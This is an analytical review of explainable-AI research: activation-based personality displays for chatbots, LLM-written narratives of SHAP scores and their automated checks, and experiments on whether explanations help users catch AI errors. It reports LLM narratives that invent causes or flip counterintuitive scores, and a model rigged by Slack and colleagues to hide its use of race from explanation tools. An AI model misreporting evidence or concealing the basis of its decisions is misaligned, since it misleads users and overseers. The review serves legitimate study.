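This requires no training, unlike a probe. To score a new system prompt, the tool takes the activation a at the prompt's last token and measures how far it extends in the direction of v:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in a and v and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the average activations were (5, 1) for empathetic responses and (1, 4) for detached ones. Then v is (4, −3), and its length is 5. A prompt with activation (3, 1) scores (12 − 3) / 5 = 1.8, which is on the empathetic side, and one with activation (1, 3) scores (4 − 9) / 5 = −1, which is on the detached side.

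The researchers built eight such vectors and rescaled the scores so that −1 and 1 matched the most extreme prompts they could get a language model to write. A sunburst chart (a ring of wedges, with longer wedges for stronger traits) showed each vector as two opposite traits, such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic".

To check the scores, they had a language model write 25 more prompts for each trait, at five levels of intensity. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the intended level explained. An R² of 1 means a perfect straight-line fit.

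| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Encouragement, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

For hallucination, about two-thirds of the variation was unrelated to the intended level. The researchers suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, which seems right. A system prompt can usually produce a warm tone, but a chatbot told to be truthful will still invent things when it doesn't know the answer. A user who sees a long "truthful" wedge could easily take it as a guarantee that the chatbot's facts are correct.

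Even the good fits only show how closely the scores match the level of a trait that each prompt was supposed to request. The researchers did not read the chatbot's replies for this check, so it can't establish that a prompt with a high empathy score produces empathetic replies. They also used the same prompts to choose which layer to read, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

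### Eighty people write a support chatbot

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would offer emotional support. Participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Then 42 saw the sunburst, and the other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

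The predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers analysed. They excluded toxicity because no prompt scored as toxic. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, Pataranutaporn called this a blind spot and said that people had incorrectly predicted their chatbot's personality.

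The study does not support such a strong conclusion, because the researchers compared the predictions with the tool's scores, not with the chatbots' behaviour. Suppose someone writes a caring prompt and predicts an empathy of 9 out of 10, but the tool gives it 0.5 because a language model once wrote something far more gushing. The researchers would count that person as too optimistic, even if every reader would have rated the replies a 9. The large error for "factual" is especially doubtful, since it depends on the hallucination vector.

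The count of 11 also includes some errors twice. Participants gave only eight ratings, each on a scale between two opposite traits, so someone who placed the chatbot too close to "funny" also placed it too far from "serious", and the study reports both errors. The same applies to "casual" and "formal", and to "honest" and "sycophantic". Karny and colleagues also warn that converting people's ratings to the tool's scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

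Participants had some idea of what their prompts would do. Their predictions correlated positively with the tool's scores for all 15 traits. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people whose prompts scored higher generally predicted higher scores. They misjudged the absolute scores, but nobody had explained the scale to them.

### No change in the prompts and an uncertain change in trust

People who saw the sunburst wrote 1.64 prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the group without it, and the two groups' final prompts scored much the same on every trait. This suggests that the display didn't reveal real problems, which should have led people to rewrite their prompts more often or end up with different chatbots. The people who saw it were also no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. Yet they rated the display 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see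 it again.

Karny and colleagues think the task may have been too easy, since most people can write a reasonable prompt for a supportive companion and both groups were very satisfied with the result. Participants also had only ten minutes, and some complained about the limit. One who had seen the sunburst found that a small edit changed the whole character, which would discourage anyone from making small adjustments. These are fair explanations. Another is that people couldn't act on the display, because it showed that a prompt was somewhat sycophantic but not which words were responsible.

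In the study's main positive result, people who had seen the display rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 after chatting, compared with 5.13 for those who had not (p = .042). The paper concludes that the display significantly increased trust.

But the researchers had also measured trust before anyone saw the display, and the group that was about to see it already trusted the chatbot somewhat more, though not significantly (p = .19). The groups also did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed (p = .44), which is a more direct test of the display's effect than the final rating. The final trust rating was the only one of seven questionnaire outcomes to differ significantly between the groups. With seven independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would appear significant about 30% of the time. The display may have increased trust, but this experiment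 is weak evidence that it did.

Even if the sunburst had increased trust, that would not clearly have been good. People who saw it were no better at anything the study measured, so the extra trust would have been based on its appearance. Ehsan and Riedl found something similar with the robot whose unlabelled numbers made it seem intelligent.

The participants were also both designers and users, because they wrote a chatbot's instructions and then talked to it. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a display would affect someone who opens a companion that a stranger created. That person can't change the prompt, hasn't thought about the traits beforehand, and wants to know whether to confide in the companion. A display that is useless for editing might still help with that decision, or might do harm by making a badly designed companion look carefully tested.

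The conference version (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports the same main results. In the MIT interview in July 2026, Pataranutaporn said the unchanged prompts showed that "transparency alone is not enough", and pointed to a follow-up with promising results.

### A display that follows the conversation

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) fixed several weaknesses of the first study. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reduced the list to six traits, dropping hallucination. All six had an R² of at least 0.90, and three people confirmed that a sample of the test prompts expressed roughly the intended trait levels. The new display updates after every message and flags the trait that has just changed most. A second panel shows how one trait has changed over the conversation.

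The 246 participants each chatted with two bots for ten minutes, a plain assistant and a bolder one willing to play any character. Nobody saw a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed sunburst based on the system prompt, and 80 saw the updating version. Participants rated the chatbot's traits before and after each chat. The researchers then calculated calibration error, the typical gap between these ratings and the tool's scores.

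In the first session, the error rose after people talked to the chatbot, from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing bot. In the second session, people with either display ended up closer to the chatbot's average scores than people with none, and the updating display did better than the fixed one (p = .037). The differences were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and came mostly from the role-playing bot, whose scores varied more.

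Over this study, trust in the chatbot and confidence in predicting its behavior rose among people with no display, but not among people who had one. Karny and colleagues suggest that the display tempers overconfidence. That would be valuable, but it is hard to reconcile with the first study's claim that such displays increase trust.

The main result has a more serious version of the problem with the 11 misjudged traits. The researchers showed some participants the tool's scores, then measured how closely those participants' ratings matched the scores. They reply that participants could not simply have copied the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the display showed one moment at a time. This is partly convincing, since combining a dozen readings into one judgement takes some attention. But the second panel plotted all the past readings for a trait, so participants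 could estimate the middle of the dots without understanding the chatbot.

One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 looked at the display but chose to judge the chatbot by its replies, which P224 found "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible score for empathy. The tool had scored the chatbot as unempathetic on every turn, with an average of −0.38. The study therefore records P224 as one of its worst-calibrated participants.

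Karny and colleagues treat the activations as the more reliable source because a model may have a disposition that its words conceal. This is reasonable for sycophancy, since an answer can sound sincere and still be flattery. It is harder to accept for empathy, which P224 could experience only through the replies. The tool also measures the activations at the end of the user's message, before the chatbot starts its reply.

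In two other cases, the empathy score may have reflected the topic as much as the chatbot's manner. In one, it fell sharply when the participant changed the subject to retirement savings, and in the other it was low on average over questions about national politics and personal finance. But the first participant's own impression agreed with the hidden scores. This participant saw only the fixed display, which showed a mildly empathetic chatbot, and still thought the chatbot was "incredibly robotic and uncaring".

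People who had not seen the display could settle the matter by reading the conversations and rating the replies. If their ratings were closer to the tool's scores than to the participants' unaided impressions, the display would be giving users accurate information that they had missed. If they agreed with P224, it would be leading users to distrust their own correct judgement. The TalkTuner study and both MIT experiments also lacked a placebo display.

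## Using a language model to put tool output into plain words

Users have to interpret percentages and sunburst charts themselves. A designer can instead give an explanation tool's scores or chart to a language model, ask for a few sentences of plain English, and put those sentences in the product. Unlike a chatbot justifying its own answer, the language model is describing a separate record, so anyone who has that record can check the description.

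Someone should check it, because a fluent sentence can easily contain more than the scores do. Suppose that SHAP produces these scores for a refused car loan:

| Input | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 8 months | −9 points |
| Age of car | 11 years | −6 points |

A language model might write, "Your recent move counted against you most, because people who have just moved are more likely to miss payments." The first half restates the table, but the second half adds a reason that isn't in the table. The lender's model may have learned that pattern, or it may have used a short time at an address as a proxy for youth or renting. The applicant can't tell which half came from the tool.

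### Restating the scores or telling a story

How much a language model adds to a tool's output depends partly on what the designer asks for. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) asked for little more than a restatement. Their prompt, Narrator, gives GPT-4o the name, value and SHAP score of each important input, and states what the model being explained predicts. When a house's 2,090 square feet of living space had a score of 16,382.07, GPT-4o wrote that the space raised the predicted price by about $16,400. Designers set the style by writing three to five sample narratives. Generating and grading each narrative cost about 0.4 cents.

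*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduces XAIStories, a method that uses GPT-4 to turn a tool's output into a plausible, fluent story about why a model could have made its prediction. In one case, an image classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and a counterfactual tool had found that blurring a cloud changed the classification. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The tool had shown that the cloud mattered but not why, so this explanation is only a good guess.

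At least one story also contains a factual error. The paper's example of a refused loan describes someone living "in their own house", although the data list the applicant as renting. Martens and colleagues don't mention the mistake. The applicant would notice it, but a bank employee who read only the story might not.

Zytek and colleagues would like future versions to add reasons too. If a model predicts a higher price because a house dates from 1930, the narrative might add that local buyers value the materials and history of older houses. That explanation could be true of the market but wrong about the model, which might have used the house's age as a clue to its neighbourhood.

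### Whether readers understand more

In a survey, 66 people without a data science background found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. For 36 data scientists, the figure was 77.8%, and five objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct.

Martens and colleagues also tested understanding. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and answer four questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart for a different applicant.

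| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two inputs | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the story or chart | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan ("correct" means agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, so the stories helped people understand the model's reasoning. The 50-point gain probably overstates the benefit, because GPT-4 was prompted to end every story with a summary, and people then had to pick out a summary. Predicting the effect of a change is a better test, and the gain there was 16 points. The stories did not change how often people agreed with the model. Most respondents (72.1%) preferred the stories for speed, but answering with them took 10.6% longer on average.

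In February 2026, Eidt and Feldhus presented ELIA in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. This web application applies the same approach to the internals of OLMo-2, a small open language model. One page shows which words in a prompt influenced the output, another compares the prompt's activations with those for known types of task, and a third traces features from layer to layer. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, reads each chart along with a summary of the data and writes an explanation.

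Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced students got 100%, but experience did not correlate significantly with score. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the system lowered the barrier for beginners. But they report no comparison with students who saw the charts alone, and the students often relied on the person running the session for context. The questions may simply have been easy. Eighteen people may also be too few to detect a moderate effect of experience.

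In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran a larger experiment in August 2026. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol each of seven charts from published work, including SHAP plots and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, with background on the model behind it. For each chart, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a six-part explanation that included how to read the chart, what it showed in this case, and an analogy. The 128 online participants saw every chart both with and without the text, and half of them saw the versions without text first. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model behind it worked and that they trusted that model's prediction.

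The text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01, but about a quarter of participants reported less understanding with the text. The gain in trust is less certain. When the researchers used only the first version each person saw, the gain in understanding was still 0.35 points, but the gain in trust fell to about 0.1 and was not significant (p = .40).

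Neither rating measures whether participants understood the model. The study didn't ask them factual questions about it or have them catch a wrong prediction, so it doesn't show whether any extra trust was deserved. Truss and colleagues accept that logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding. They recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

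The time people spent on each page gives some reason to suspect an illusion of understanding. Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit-board heatmap, by 0.53 points. Its explanation was about 200 words long, but participants spent a median of 14.8 seconds on the page, including the time to give ratings, compared with 16 seconds without the explanation. Few people can read 200 words that quickly, so many participants must have skimmed. Skimming may have been enough to learn that yellow marked the suspicious area, which would be real but limited understanding. In an earlier run with 63 people and text by GPT-4o, the median page time nearly doubled, but the gain in perceived understanding was only slightly larger, at 0.43 points.

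The heatmap's explanation also included the claim that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how it works. Trust still rose by 0.22 points when the researchers left out the three charts whose explanations included performance figures, so those figures can't account for the whole effect. Comparing the explanations with a placebo text of similar length and tone would have been a stronger test. The participants were also unusual end users, since 59% reported using explanation tools at least weekly. People who used such tools less often gained more.

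*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) did measure reliance, and its results are more worrying. It compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat interface where users could ask about them. Chat users understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly relied on the AI too much, and using a language model to power the chat made this worse.

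*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes how this could happen. In its scenario, a travel assistant justifies recommending a destination by recalling that the user is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. The reply fits the conversation so well that the user doesn't question it, but he can't tell whether those facts affected the recommendation.

### What an automatic check can catch

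Designers can't read every narrative before users do, so several teams have automated the checking. Explingo includes a Grader, a second GPT-4o prompt that compares each narrative with the scores. It grades accuracy, completeness and how well the style matches the designer's samples, while a formula grades length. If a narrative's grades are too low, the product can show the original chart instead.

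The Grader's accuracy grades matched human judgements on 48 of 50 test narratives and missed one of the 16 inaccurate ones. Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its prompt on those same 50 narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so it would probably do worse on new ones. It also gave zero for accuracy to every narrative in a set about PDF files, apparently because they contained words such as "larger". Zytek and colleagues point out that the Grader had no information about typical file sizes, but the Narrator had none either, so its comparisons had no basis in the scores and the zeros were arguably correct.

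An early plan for the Grader had a middle grade for narratives that were accurate but misleading. Zytek and colleagues dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. The invented sentence about moving house belongs in that category. Its input, value and direction are correct, so a check with only two grades could easily pass it.

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) used a language model to extract each input's rank, direction and value from a narrative, then compared these with the SHAP table by a simple rule. This check flagged all 60 narratives that they had generated from shuffled scores. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that the researchers had written by hand, and seven of those eight were wrong or ambiguous, so narratives written by people need checking too.

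Their method also extracts assumptions, such as the claim that football fans dislike aggressive play, but these can't be checked against the table. The researchers tried using a small language model to measure how improbable each assumption was. This worked for 42 of 47 assumptions that they had deliberately made less reasonable, but gave inconsistent results on assumptions from complete narratives, perhaps because language models are good at making odd claims sound sensible.

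Another of their experiments shows why it is worth running even a simple check that compares the directions in a narrative with those of the original scores. They reversed the direction of every score, so that a student's past failures, for example, appeared to improve the chance of passing. Depending on the language model, the resulting narratives gave 15% to 31% of the inputs their original, more sensible direction. With ordinary scores, the models got at most about 4% of directions wrong. Language models thus seem to tend to reverse scores that conflict with common sense. A designer who is looking for a spurious correlation, or who must disclose a strange but true reason for refusing a loan, needs the scores that a language model is most likely to change.

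A product can also use the check to repair the prose. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that sends any errors in rank, direction or value back to the language model for revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models, three rounds reduced the number of narratives with errors by 90%. Some versions also had an agent that asked for smoother prose, but the paper reports improvement with all five models only for versions without that agent. The system's check does not cover assumptions, so an invented cause could remain after every round.

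ELIA's checker is meant to cover such claims. Qwen2.5-VL lists the factual claims in its explanation. The software then compares numerical claims directly with the data and prompts Qwen to judge whether more abstract ones are plausible given the data. Eidt and Feldhus limit the risk of the model approving its own mistakes by adding fixed rules. Depending on the kind of explanation, 86.8% to 100% of claims passed.

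Some of the claims that passed go well beyond the evidence. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one claim was that the model "recognized the need to start a new sentence". The checker marked this "Verified" because the tokens involved had high attribution scores, which don't show that the model recognised anything. Another claim, based on high activations, was that the model was confident in its output. The checker approved this too, on the general principle that late layers combine information, without looking at the probability of the output. ELIA shows these verdicts to users, who may reasonably take "Verified" to mean that someone has established the cause.

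### When the tool is wrong

Even a perfect check of the prose against the tool's output would not show whether the tool was right about the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the SHAP table is correct, and He and Martens assume the same. Truss and colleagues distinguish a chart that misrepresents the model from text that misrepresents the chart.

Slack and colleagues rigged a model so that it used race while explanation tools often attributed its decisions to an irrelevant input. A language model could accurately describe the tools' output, including rank, direction and value, and users would then read a clear and carefully checked account that left out race. If a narrative did mention race, the check would flag that true statement as an error.

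Testing the tool requires experiments on the model itself. Eidt and Feldhus ran some for ELIA. Switching off the features and paths ELIA had identified changed the output's probability much more than switching off random ones. This is evidence that ELIA chose relevant components, but it doesn't show that everything Qwen writes about them is correct.

For the car loan, a designer could rerun the application with several lengths of time at the address. If the result changed, the letter could truthfully say that time at the address affected it. The claim that people who have just moved miss more payments would need separate evidence from the lender's records. Even if the records supported it, they would not show that the model relied on that pattern, so the designer should leave the claim out.

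## Experiments on whether explanations help users catch errors

Even when an explanation describes the model correctly, users may not notice that the model's answer is wrong. Researchers test this by showing people an AI's answers, some right and some wrong. They compare the decisions of people who also see explanations with those of people who don't.

Early results were discouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews two papers from 2021. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Showing people which features of an apartment mattered to the model did not make them and the model together more accurate than the better of the two alone. Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of texts and answer logic questions with help from an AI. People who saw explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people,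 but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

### Accepting more answers, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations led people to agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. If the AI is usually right, this looks like better decision-making. Take yes-or-no questions on which the AI is right in a share p of cases. People accept a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, so their share of correct decisions is

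p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If an explanation makes people x percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by (2p − 1)x, where p is the share of answers the AI gets right. When the AI is right 75% of the time, a ten-point rise in acceptance increases correct decisions by five points, even though people are no better at spotting mistakes. When the AI is right half the time, the same rise has no effect on the share of correct decisions.

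Some of the gain in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right in 75% of cases, may be of this kind. Adding explanations raised calibrated reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = .387), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

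In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how persuasive an explanation is. Working from a table of facts about a person, half of the 320 participants predicted whether the person's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a student would pass a class. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the rest also saw it justified in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, and participants found out after each of their 20 decisions whether it was correct.

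Accuracy did not measurably change (p = .44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive narratives would reduce it. The type of explanation did affect how often people followed the AI (p = .03). People followed it significantly more often with the neutral narrative than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive narratives had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language made people suspicious.

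Since GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, following it more often might have raised accuracy slightly. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people with narratives followed more of the wrong predictions, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The experiment could still have missed a small benefit, because by the formula above, following both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often would have raised accuracy by only two points.

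### Science problems that readers can't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used an AI that was wrong half the time, so people could not improve their score just by accepting more answers. Their 125 participants, all high-school graduates, each judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had studied these subjects but mostly could not solve the problems. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

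The language model DeepSeek-R1 produced all the answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

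The main measure was false trust, the share of the answers people accepted as right that were wrong. It depends on how many right answers people accept as well as how many wrong ones. For example, people who saw reasoning traces accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. There were as many right answers as wrong ones, so false trust was 54 / (75 + 54), or 41.9%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
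|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The paper's figures for correct judgements vary by up to 1.3 points between tables. These are the ones that match its acceptance rates.)

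In Palod and colleagues' table, false trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. Yet they conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, and call them "persuasive but not informative". They acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote, where they suggest that people with limited knowledge could not judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave people some useful information.

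The result for reasoning traces is especially hard to reconcile with the conclusion. People who saw traces accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted 15 percentage points more of the right ones. If the traces had only persuaded people, they would have accepted more of both. The result for the one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, because people who saw it accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones.

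The significance tests are inconclusive. They compare each group with the one that saw arguments for and against, and only two of the 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance were significant. People who saw both sides judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = .032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided argument (p = .017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for 12 comparisons. The margins of error for false trust also overlap widely, at 38% to 57% for people who saw only the answer and 32% to 50% for people who saw both sides.

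Arguments for and against an answer still look promising. People who saw them accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but the answers they accepted were correct slightly more often. The arguments therefore don't seem to have made people more suspicious in general, and it isn't obvious how they helped. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could make on such a problem, such as forgetting to halve a result, none of which the AI had made. Objections to wrong answers may have been more specific, which readers could have noticed, but the paper doesn't compare them with objections to correct answers.

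Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. DeepSeek-V3 had written the arguments without seeing how DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem, so the explanations people rated best could not have been based on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were more often correct when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). A designer who chose explanations by asking users whether they were helpful would probably pick the wrong ones.

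### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from explanations on one task and a large benefit on another. They ran three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer.

The first two experiments used puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the student picks the missing panel from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 students chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. After seeing an explanation, they could change their answer again. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image. To make the heatmap, the researchers covered one small square of the image at a time and recorded how much this changed the score that a specialised neural network gave its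 answer.

| | Before the AI's answer | After the answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, with no increase in confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence (p = .010) but did not improve their accuracy (p = .960). In 206 cases, a student's first answer had differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong in these cases, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but its results resemble those of the Neural Transparency study, where a chart may have raised trust without improving anything else.

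In the second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten puzzles. Those without AI help got 24.6% right. Those with it got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and also seeing text, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%.

Error recovery was 16.2% for students who saw Claude's explanations and 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences between the four groups with AI help were not significant (p = .055), so this is not strong evidence that fluent text hides mistakes. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and argued that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. The researchers changed the title and softened the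 argument in August 2026.

This comparison has other limitations. The text came from Claude and the probabilities from the specialised network, so the two groups may have faced different mistakes. Error recovery also required students to find the right panel, which they could rarely do unaided, so some may have realised that the AI was wrong without being able to correct it.

Cohen and colleagues also applied a rule to the answers from students who had seen the probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have given 69.5% correct answers, compared with the 60.5% these students achieved. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it needs testing on new people. If it holds up, a product might gain more by deciding when to ask for human judgement than by explaining every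 answer.

The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
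| Human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations did significantly better than every other group (p < .001), and better than ChatGPT-5 itself. They would have scored only 60% by accepting every answer, so they must have been distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the answer. About 16 points of that gain came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Even so, they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

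This is good evidence that explanations can help, though the size of the effect may not be typical. Each group had 20 students, and error recovery was measured on just four questions, so one unusually clear explanation could have raised it a lot. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, probably by mistake in copying, so it is unclear whether the difference in error recovery was statistically significant.

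Explanations helped on the language task but not on the picture task. Cohen and colleagues think this may be partly because students had to translate Claude's words back into shapes. But they also point out that the two tasks used different models, explanations and probabilities. For example, ChatGPT-5 was often very confident in its wrong LSAT answers, which may be why probabilities did not help there.

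### Looking for a mistake in the reasoning

People may also find mistakes more easily in some formats than in others. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept 27 problems that it had solved correctly in every format and planted one error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the solutions. In this part of the study, each of 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, and pointed to the step that was wrong.

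| Format | Overall favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

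The most popular format was a plan followed by its execution. With it, people raised more than twice as many false alarms as with plain step-by-step reasoning and missed far more of the planted errors. People most often said that a series of smaller questions made errors easiest to locate. They found most of the planted errors in that format, but they also raised more false alarms than with any other.

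Participants' preferences partly matched the results, however. Plain step-by-step reasoning tied for second overall, and participants rated it the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most. The format that nobody chose as a favourite had fewer false alarms than most, but plain step-by-step reasoning had fewer still and was better for locating errors.

The false-alarm rates are also based on very few judgements, because each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit two and five false alarms among 26 correct solutions, a difference of only three. The gap in locating errors is much larger and therefore more convincing. The study reports no significance tests for its main results. Participants also knew that they were looking for mistakes, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users would.

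### Can the reader check the explanation?

Fok and Weld offer an account that might explain why explanations sometimes help and sometimes don't. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can quickly follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. (This works only in one direction, since a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one.)

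Feature attribution usually doesn't let users check whether a prediction is correct. Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and shows that age was the most important input. A judge who sees this learns something about the model, but little about whether the defendant will reoffend. If the attribution matches the judge's expectations, it may make a wrong prediction more convincing.

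The account also implies that faithfulness matters much less than most researchers in explainable AI assume, at least for decisions about single cases. An explanation that shows a path through a maze is useful if the path reaches the exit, even if the AI found the answer another way. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people who debug a model or want to predict how it will behave on new cases.

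To support their account, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from 25 earlier papers. They judged that the explanations allowed checking in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, the AI's answers and confidence scores had the same effect without explanations. Such a clean split is partly a reason for caution, because they classified studies whose results were already known, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is a matter of judgement.

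The newer experiments provide a better test, and some of their results fit well. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the narratives about students' study habits could not show whether a student had passed, and they did not improve accuracy. Participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment could check each step of a solution against the problem, and they found nearly all the planted errors when the reasoning was presented as plain steps. But the task was designed to be checkable, since every planted error was in a visible step.

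The results on the visual puzzles fit Fok and Weld's account less well. The explanations did not help, even though a student could have checked Claude's text against the grid if it proposed a rule, such as that each row has one more shape than the last. Fok and Weld regard verification as a matter of degree, so they could reply that checking a verbal rule against eight panels takes too much effort.

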